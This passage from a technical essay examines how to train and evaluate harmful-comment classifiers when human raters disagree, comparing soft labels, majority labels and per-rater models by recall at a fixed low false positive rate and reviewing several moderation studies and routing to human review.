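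To see how much this matters, suppose the newspaper wants to tell two kinds of comment apart by their average targets. If it has n comments of each kind, the difference between the averages has a variance of (v₁ + v₂) / n, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single comment's target. For the expected difference d to equal two standard errors, it needs:

n = 4 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

- **Vote fractions:** The variance of a three-vote fraction is η(1 − η) / 3, which gives 0.0533 and 0.0158. With d = 0.15, n is about 12.
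- **Majority labels:** If m is the chance of a harmful majority, the variance is m(1 − m), which gives 0.0932 and 0.0072. With d = 0.0968, n is about 43.

Majority labels therefore require about 3.5 times as many comments, even though each comment has three votes in both cases. The ratio differs elsewhere on the scale.

| Rater fractions to tell apart | Comments of each kind, using vote fractions | Comments of each kind, using majority labels | Ratio |
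|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 66 | 87 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 12 | 43 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 and 0.99 | 48 | 620 | 13 |

Soft labels therefore help least when η is near 0.5, where the majority label switches between harmful and not harmful, and help much more on comments that nearly everyone finds harmful.

Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 comments, 95% of raters would object to each of 200 comments, 80% would object to each of another 200, and nobody would object to the rest. If one random rater labels each comment, a classifier that ranks the 95% group first has a recall of 52% at an FPR of 0.1%. A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart has a recall of 19%. At an FPR of 1%, both have a recall of 100%. Their AUCs are 0.998 and 0.997, and if both flag all 400 comments, they have the same accuracy and F1 score. An experiment that reported only AUC, accuracy and F1 would miss nearly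 all of the benefit of telling the two groups apart.

The 3.5 figure measures a saving in labelled comments, and it can't be used to predict how much recall would improve. A language model's earlier training may already let it rate a death threat as worse than a crude joke, in which case it needs few labels of either kind to rank them.

### Uneven panels and noisy fractions

If panels vary in size, majority labels can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data. A panel of 11 returns a harmful majority for 98.8% of comments with an η of 0.80, while a panel of three does so for 97.2% of comments with an η of 0.90. If the comments rated by larger panels have recognisable wording, a classifier trained on majority labels could learn to rank the 0.80 comments above the 0.90 ones. This could happen with the Jigsaw data, because disputed comments got extra ratings.

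Collecting extra votes this way also distorts soft labels. Suppose three people rate each comment, and seven more rate it if the first three disagree. A comment with an η of 0.90 then has an average soft label of 0.95, because a panel that is unanimous by chance never gets the seven votes that might have corrected it. The classifier's score therefore no longer estimates η, although the order of comments stays the same if the newspaper follows the same procedure for all of them. Entering each comment once per vote removes the distortion, because the ten-vote panels then count for more and the average is exactly 0.90.

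Small panels also make individual fractions noisy. The noise averages out over many similar comments, but a large model that trains on the same data many times can memorise the noise. One remedy is to pull the fractions away from 0 and 1. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, replaces k votes out of N with (k + 1) / (N + 2). Three votes out of three become 0.80, and six out of six become 0.875, so the value is closer to 1 when a unanimous panel is larger. The study uses these values to score classifiers, but a developer could also train on them.

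This formula has two drawbacks for a low-FPR classifier. It turns zero votes out of three into 0.20, which is far too high for an ordinary comment when only 2% of comments are harmful. It can also reverse the order of comments rated by panels of different sizes. A comment with an η of 0.90 and three raters gets 0.74 on average, while one with an η of 0.85 and six raters gets 0.76. Pulling the fractions towards the actual rate of harm would fix only the first drawback.

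### What the experiments measured

Most experiments with these methods report F1, accuracy or the distance between predicted and actual vote shares. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested a model with a separate output head for each rater on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the posts for hate speech, with at least three raters per post. Measured against majority labels, the model's F1 score was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels.

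That gain could reflect nothing more than a stricter threshold. The heads raised precision from 49.5% to 59.0% but lowered recall from 68.8% to 60.0%, which implies about 40% fewer false alarms. Raising the ordinary classifier's threshold would also have reduced false alarms and caught less hate speech. At the heads' FPR, its recall could have been anywhere from 41%, if the higher threshold removed flags at random, to 69%, if it removed only false alarms. The heads' 60% lies within this range, so the experiment doesn't show which model has the better ROC curve.

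The same paper has mixed results for six emotion-labelling tasks. The heads had a higher F1 score on two of them, or on four after the researchers removed raters with few labels. The scores of the two methods largely overlapped.

Besides vote shares, soft labels can use the confidence that raters state in their own answers, as in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023). On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the average F1 over all classes (macro-F1) rose from 73.1 with hard labels to 75.2 with the best soft labels. On fact-checks sorted by topic, it rose from 69.0 to 71.1. Raters had agreed with high confidence on most of the test items, so the gains were not confined to disputed items. But neither dataset is about harm, and stated confidence is no substitute for η, because five readers can all be certain about the councillor comment and still split three to two.

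Wu and colleagues also found that soft labels roughly halved the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, regardless of the raters' doubts. It reduced the error on the fact-checks just as much without improving F1, so better calibration is not evidence of a better ranking.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared three ways of training the same language model on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. They trained it on majority votes (hard labels), on vote fractions (soft labels), and with a separate output head for each of 106 raters. With either hard or soft labels, accuracy was 80% on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones, a drop of 22 points. With separate heads, it fell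 from 83% to 55%, a drop of 28 points. They conclude that the problem is structural and that developers need to change how they collect labels.

Much of that drop could occur with a perfect classifier. Suppose 60% of readers object to each of a set of comments, panels of three supply the labels, and the classifier correctly predicts "harmful" for every comment. It matches the majority label on 77% of the comments with a unanimous panel and 60% of those with a split panel, even though the comments are equally divisive and the two groups differ only by which readers happened to be on each panel. Sorting posts by their votes and then scoring a classifier against the majority of those same votes produces a gap whatever the training method. A method's failure to close the gap is therefore weak evidence about how well it ranks posts.

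Many of the disputes would also disappear if the classifier only had to separate harmful posts from normal ones. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, every rater chose either hateful or offensive, and they disagreed only about which.

*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) merged the hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain and also used two private datasets, one of toxic questions and one of chatbot responses. Three people and three language models labelled each training item. Soft labels beat majority labels on all three datasets, by 1 point on questions, 3 on HateXplain and 6 on responses. These are the clearest gains for soft labels on harm data, but they are only in accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from three-to-three ties, which a soft label records as 0.5, whereas a majority label has to be either toxic or non-toxic.

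Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two language models on hard labels, on soft labels and with a separate head for each rater. None of the 16 comparisons with hard-label training showed a clear difference in macro-F1. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' vote shares on contested comments in seven of eight settings, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight.

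The result on unanimous comments could mean lower recall at a low FPR, where recall comes mostly from comments that every rater calls harmful. But if soft-label training just lowers all the top scores from 0.99 to 0.90, the scores move further from the votes while the ranking stays the same, and so does recall at a given FPR. The test set is too small to show whether recall falls. It has about 780 comments labelled not sexist, so an FPR of 1% allows seven false alarms and an FPR of 0.1% allows none.

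Bazaid and Zubiaga also asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, how many of the three raters would call each comment sexist. Asking for a count gave a slightly higher macro-F1 than asking for a yes or no (0.81 against 0.80). But the model can give only four answers (zero to three), so an operator couldn't set the threshold for an FPR of 1%.

| Data | Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual raters |
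|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues) | F1 | 57.3 | – | 59.5 |
| Vaccine tweets (Wu and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 73.1 | 75.2 | – |
| HateXplain, three classes (Muhumuza and colleagues) | Accuracy | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| HateXplain, two classes (Cheng and colleagues) | Accuracy | 71.4% | 74.3% | 77.2% |
| Toxic questions (Cheng and colleagues) | Accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
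| Toxic responses (Cheng and colleagues) | Accuracy | 79.2% | 85.5% | 81.1% |
| Arabic comments (Bazaid and Zubiaga) | Macro-F1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements shared task, the field's main competition, in which 15 teams predicted vote shares and individual raters' answers. The three best systems predicted each rater's answers first and derived the vote shares from them. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference rather than harm. The 2023 competition did include hate speech, but it scored entries by cross-entropy and F1, which don't measure recall at a low false positive rate.

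None of these experiments reports recall at a fixed low FPR, and a limited search of the literature found no comparison of soft and hard labels on harm data that does. Recall alone is hard to interpret because a model can raise it by predicting the positive class more often, which can also raise the FPR. For example, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that soft labels raised recall on implicit arguments from 61% to 71%. Majority voting had moved many of these arguments into the "none" class, so the soft-label model may only have predicted arguments more often. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

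Reporting recall at a fixed FPR is not difficult. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this for safety classifiers at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, but it compares prompts rather than training labels.

### When new raters look like a better method

Training on individual raters' labels lets a developer choose whose opinions count. If the developer also changes whose labels the test uses, readers can mistake the change in target for an improvement in method.

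Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are remarks that 95% of general readers and 60% of a minority group would call harmful. Another 100 are about that group, and 60% of general readers and 95% of the group would call them harmful. Nobody would call the other 9,800 harmful. The table shows the recall of an ideal classifier at an FPR of 0.1%, with one random vote per comment as the reference label.

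| Votes used in training | Tested on general readers | Tested on the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| General readers | 66% | 10% |
| Minority group | 10% | 66% |
| Half from each | 22% | 22% |

A developer might train an ordinary classifier on general readers' labels and a multi-rater model on the minority group's labels, then test both on the minority group's labels. Recall would appear to rise from 10% to 66%. If both were tested on general readers' labels instead, recall would appear to fall sharply. The newspaper may have good reasons to give more weight to the people a remark is about, but doing so changes the target, and the higher recall would come from that change rather than from the training method.

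The choice of raters noticeably affects results. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for a toxicity classifier. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of two of the three Moroccan raters on 83% to 85% of comments, but matched the third's on only 73%. The third rater called far fewer comments sexist. Dropping that rater would raise the model's average agreement by about four points without any change to the model.

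Knowing who the raters are can also improve a model's measured accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury learning model's average error was 0.61 points when it predicted one person's rating, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. For the average rating of ten people, the errors were 0.27 and 0.41. Gordon and colleagues attribute the second gain to the model's knowledge of which ten people had rated each comment. A newspaper that makes one decision for all its readers doesn't have that information, so these results don't show that the model would rank comments better for a panel of raters it can't identify. The shared task has a similar limitation, because every rater in its test data also appeared in the training data.

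A few verified labels can sometimes help a classifier more than a better way of combining the other labels. Cheng and colleagues had 1,000 verified examples for each of their private datasets. On toxic responses, a classifier trained only on the verified examples reached 85.0% accuracy, almost as high as soft-label training on 28,194 examples (85.5%). On toxic questions, which have 15 categories, it reached only 65.3%, against 74.8% for soft-label training. Their method, which uses the verified examples to learn how much weight to give each rater's vote, reached 89.8% on responses and 78.4% on questions. Part of its lead over plain soft labels therefore probably comes from learning which raters agree with the test labels.

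*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several ways to combine noisy and clean labels. After a final round of training on clean labels, which the test also used, every model had an AUC between 94.86% and 94.94%. The models could still have differed in recall at low false positive rates.

### An experiment at a fixed false positive rate

A developer could test soft labels properly by collecting five votes on each of 50,000 comments. The developer would use the same 250,000 votes to train the same base model in four ways, with majority labels, soft labels, repeated comments or per-rater heads. Each method would use the same number of training steps and several random seeds.

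Another classifier should be trained on a single vote for each of 250,000 comments, which takes as many ratings as five votes for each of 50,000. A vote carries the same information about η whether it is used alone or averaged with others, and this classifier would train on five times as many texts. If it performed better, the budget would be better spent on more comments than on larger panels.

The test needs about 100,000 comments from ordinary traffic, so that an FPR of 0.1% allows roughly 100 false alarms. None of the people who rated the training comments should rate these. Each comment would have three reference labels:

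- **One new rater's vote**, which shows how well each classifier predicts readers' opinions.
- **The majority of 11 new raters**, which is closer to the view of the whole population.
- **A ruling by trained reviewers under a written policy**, which shows whether better predictions of opinion also help to enforce rules.

Collecting eleven votes and a ruling on every comment would be expensive. The developer could instead collect them for every comment that any of the classifiers ranks in its top 2%, plus a random sample of the others, and weight the results to account for the sampling. The raters and reviewers shouldn't see the classifiers' scores.

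If the theory is right, soft labels will help most at an FPR of 0.1% when each reference label comes from a single new rater, and the advantage will shrink as the training set grows. If soft labels raise F1 but not recall at any fixed FPR, they have only moved the threshold. If they improve results measured against readers' votes but not against the rulings, they have made the classifier better at predicting opinion, which is of little use to a platform that enforces a written policy.

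A smaller version is possible with existing data from Kumar and colleagues' survey, which has five ratings on each of 107,620 comments. Setting aside a fifth of the comments and a fifth of the raters for testing would leave about four votes on each of 86,000 training comments, and about 21,500 test votes by new raters on new comments. That is enough for a rough comparison at an FPR of 1%, but not at 0.1%, where there would be at most about 20 false alarms. Each test comment would have only about one vote from a new rater, so comparing the classifiers against a panel or a written policy would still require new labels.

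## Setting contested items aside for review

Every test so far has required a yes or no for each comment. A developer can avoid this for contested comments by dropping them from the test, giving them a separate label, or sending them to a human moderator. Dropping them changes the classifier's score without changing how much harm it catches. A separate label only postpones the decision. A moderator makes the decision, but readers won't necessarily like it any better than the classifier's.

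### Dropping contested comments from the test

Suppose the newspaper removes the 1,000 comments with an η of 0.30 or 0.60 from its 10,000-comment test and still uses one random reader's vote as the reference label. An FPR of 0.1% now allows 8.7 false alarms, so the classifier can flag 174 of the 200 comments with an η of 0.95.

| | All comments | Without contested comments |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful votes in the test | 668 | 278 |
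| Recall ceiling at 0.1% FPR | 26.5% | 60% |
| Harmful votes caught at 0.1% FPR | 177 | 166 |
| Recall ceiling at 1% FPR | 47% | 69% |
| Harmful votes caught at 1% FPR | 315 | 191 |

Setting contested comments aside more than doubles the recall ceiling at a 0.1% false positive rate, because it removes 390 of the 668 harmful votes from the test. The classifier catches slightly fewer harmful votes than before, because a test with fewer harmless votes allows fewer false alarms at the same rate. The 166 harmful votes it catches are about a quarter of the original 668.

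Gordon and colleagues object to this kind of filtering because it hides opinions that users still hold, and because the same kinds of comment will keep arriving once the classifier is in use. The second problem can lead to a poor choice of threshold. In the reduced test, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 flag the same 200 comments, for an FPR of 0.11%. On the full set, the FPR is 1.4% at a threshold of 0.5 and 6.6% at 0.2. The newspaper could not see this difference until readers complained.

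A developer doesn't know η, so they would probably keep only the comments on which all three raters agreed. In the example, this removes about 950 comments but leaves in the contested ones on which the raters agreed by chance. The recall ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% is then 79%, compared with 39% for majority labels on the full set.

Recall on clear-cut harm is still worth knowing, but the developer should report what share of the harmful votes was left out (here, 58%) and set the threshold on the full test set.

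### Dropping them from the training data

A better argument for removing contested items from training is that their majority labels give the classifier contradictory examples. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, describe a post that 49% of raters call very toxic and the rest call clearly civil. Its majority label is "civil", but a similar post could easily end up "toxic". Pavlopoulos and Likas move such posts into a third class during training, then ignore that class at test time and choose between toxic and civil.

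They count a post as polarised if the histogram of its ratings has a second peak. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 have two peaks. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 have only one, even though the raters split three to two if a 3 counts as toxic. The measure therefore misses milder disputes, and it can't be used on yes-or-no votes, which never have a second peak by this definition.

The third class raised macro-F1 by one point on two datasets and by six on another, which had only 313 training posts. Pavlopoulos and Likas tuned the cut-off for polarisation but did not tune the ordinary classifier, which alone might explain a one-point gain. They kept polarised posts in the test, which meets part of Gordon and colleagues' objection. Removing those posts would have made the ordinary classifier look better. On a sample of Civil Comments, its AUC was 0.92 on posts whose ratings had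 one peak and 0.71 on the rest.

Deleting contested comments from the training data is riskier than relabelling them. A classifier trained only on comments with an η of 0.95 or 0.01 gets no training signal to rank the 0.60 group below the 0.95 group. If it scored the two groups alike, its recall at an FPR of 0.1% would be no better than the majority predictor's 4%. Adding a third class trains the classifier to distinguish the two groups, but the paper reports only F1 and AUC, so whether this improves recall at low FPRs is unknown.

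### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Some safety classifiers also output the third label when deployed. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of classifiers that label a prompt or answer safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" is meant for content whose harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently in different applications. An operator can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

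The "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models, not people. The developers split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and any text on which the two models disagreed was marked controversial. (The report says that extra safe examples produced the stricter model, but it also finds that they make a model more permissive, so it has probably swapped the two.) A larger model later cleaned up the labels. The label therefore marks texts near a model's decision boundary. These may often be texts people disagree about, but the report doesn't compare the label with human votes.

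The developers also trained a version without the third label. The table gives F1 scores for the medium-sized model.

| Test set | No third label | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

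The better mode beats the two-label version on all five benchmarks, but which mode is better depends on how strict the benchmark is. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely, while others require blocking them before they reach the chatbot.

The headline averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which gives the largest model 90.0 on English prompts. With either mode fixed in advance, its average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older classifier. An operator can choose the mode that suits its policy, but it has to know in advance which one that is, and the better mode varies between evaluations. On English prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual test set, strict mode scored 92.1 and loose mode 74.8. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper by another team, reports the opposite order in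 English, with loose mode at 89.4 and strict mode at 81.1.

Strict and loose modes are in effect two thresholds. The two-label model was tested at only one, so the table doesn't show that it would do worse if its threshold were also varied. Having two settings also doesn't help much with an FPR limit of 0.1%, unless one of them happens to meet it. To get a lower FPR than loose mode gives, an operator would need to rank the texts within the unsafe class.

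### Which comments to send to a moderator

The collaborative moderation framework by Villate-Castillo and colleagues uses predicted disagreement to decide which comments a person should review. They trained one language model on about 316,000 of the Jigsaw comments with ten or more raters to classify whether a comment is toxic and predict its disagreement score (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split).

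The framework then applies conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled comments to calculate how wide a prediction must be to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, here 90%. A comment goes to a moderator if its prediction includes both "toxic" and "non-toxic", or if its predicted range of disagreement extends above a limit the moderators set.

In the standard version, the classifier would have been wrong about 41% or 42% of the comments it sent to review because it was unsure of the label. Learning to predict disagreement made little difference, since the figure was 41% for a model without that task. The predicted ranges of disagreement that met the 90% target covered at least 63% of the scale on average, so raters of a comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.5 could be anywhere from nearly unanimous to almost evenly split.

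Such wide ranges mean that moderators have to review many comments. With the limit set to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, most versions also flagged 55% to 65% of the unambiguous ones. At those rates, the newspaper would send its moderators about 5,000 uncontested comments to catch 850 contested ones. The real number might be lower, because ordinary traffic contains more plainly harmless comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework on a realistic mix.

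The most contested comments may not be the best ones to send for review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a penalty of 5 to missed harm, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. If half of raters object to a comment, removing it carries an average penalty of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so a review gains nothing. Reviews reduce the average penalty most when one rater in six objects, because publishing and removing then carry the same penalty.

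An operator that must avoid false alarms weights the two errors the opposite way. Suppose the newspaper assigns a penalty of 9 to wrongly hiding a comment, 1 to missing a harmful one and 0.5 to reviewing one.

| Rater fraction η | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Hide |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 | Review |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.30 | Publish |
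| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.91 | Publish |

Only 300 of the 1,000 contested comments are worth a moderator's time. This assumes that a review settles whether a comment is harmful, but Yadav describes review as a transfer of authority that may not uncover the truth.

The newspaper would still have to find those 300. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments and found that its confidence didn't help identify the quarter with the most rater disagreement (AUC 0.46). Its confidence was often highest on sarcastic comments that split the raters. Asking it six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how uncertain its answers were across them raised the AUC to 0.75. On hate speech data from another source, the same method had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

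The model's confidence did better at reducing costs, but Yadav attributes this to luck. The model overestimates toxicity so much that a score of 0.5 corresponds to about 24% of raters objecting, which happens to be near the one-in-six share at which review is most useful. Recalibrating the model or changing the costs could remove the advantage. A developer with well-calibrated probabilities should use the expected costs directly.

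Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had one language model judge each comment five times, with prompts that stressed different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. At least four of the five verdicts agreed on only 238 of 1,000 comments, so sending the other 762 to a moderator would be impractical. They single out the 127 comments that drew similar written reasons but different verdicts, since these might reflect a conflict of values. Using both reasons and verdicts to identify the comments that most divided human raters gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone. But the method can't distinguish a conflict of values from missing context, and they haven't tried it with moderators.

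*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which sends a text to review if the system treats its plain English version differently from a version that mixes languages. This rule detects instability in the classifier rather than disagreement among people about what is harmful.

### When moderators disagree too

Review by a moderator who votes like a random reader can make the results worse. Suppose the newspaper automatically hides all 200 comments with an η of 0.95 and sends each of the 1,000 contested ones to a single moderator, who hides 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Measured against another reader's vote, recall is 54% at an FPR of 2.5%. A classifier that ranks by η would reach 62% recall at the same FPR without moderators.

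Moderators often disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven of these decisions belonged to a case where different moderators took opposite actions. This probably understates the disagreement, because cases reviewed by only one moderator count as undisputed. An earlier study cited by Gordon and colleagues found that pairs of expert moderators in one popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

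Some of the Reddit disputes are people correcting software. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the bot removed something and a person reversed the removal. Moderators are useful for this, but the paper's figures for the share of disputes involving a bot range from under half to over 90%. In disputes between people, the moderator who overruled a colleague had on average 51 more days of experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. More senior moderators could equally be getting the last word because of their rank, particularly as the paper treats the final action as the correct one.

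Moderators help most when they have information the classifier lacks, such as the rest of the thread or a set of written rules. Under the editors' rules, 220 of the 1,000 contested comments are harmful, and a classifier that ranks by η has a recall of at most 50% at an FPR of 0.1%. Moderators who applied the rules perfectly would raise recall to 100%. But to stay within the FPR limit, they could wrongly hide at most nine of the 780 contested comments that the rules allow, an error rate of about 1.2%. Few moderation teams are that consistent on hard cases, so the newspaper would probably need a second opinion before hiding a contested comment.

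Review also takes time. A site can hold a comment for an hour until a moderator sees it, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. A chatbot company would need an automatic fallback for contested requests, such as sending them to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with blocked biology queries.

A moderator's decision is more useful if the editor turns it into a written rule, because moderators can then judge similar comments the same way and the developer can retrain the classifier to match.
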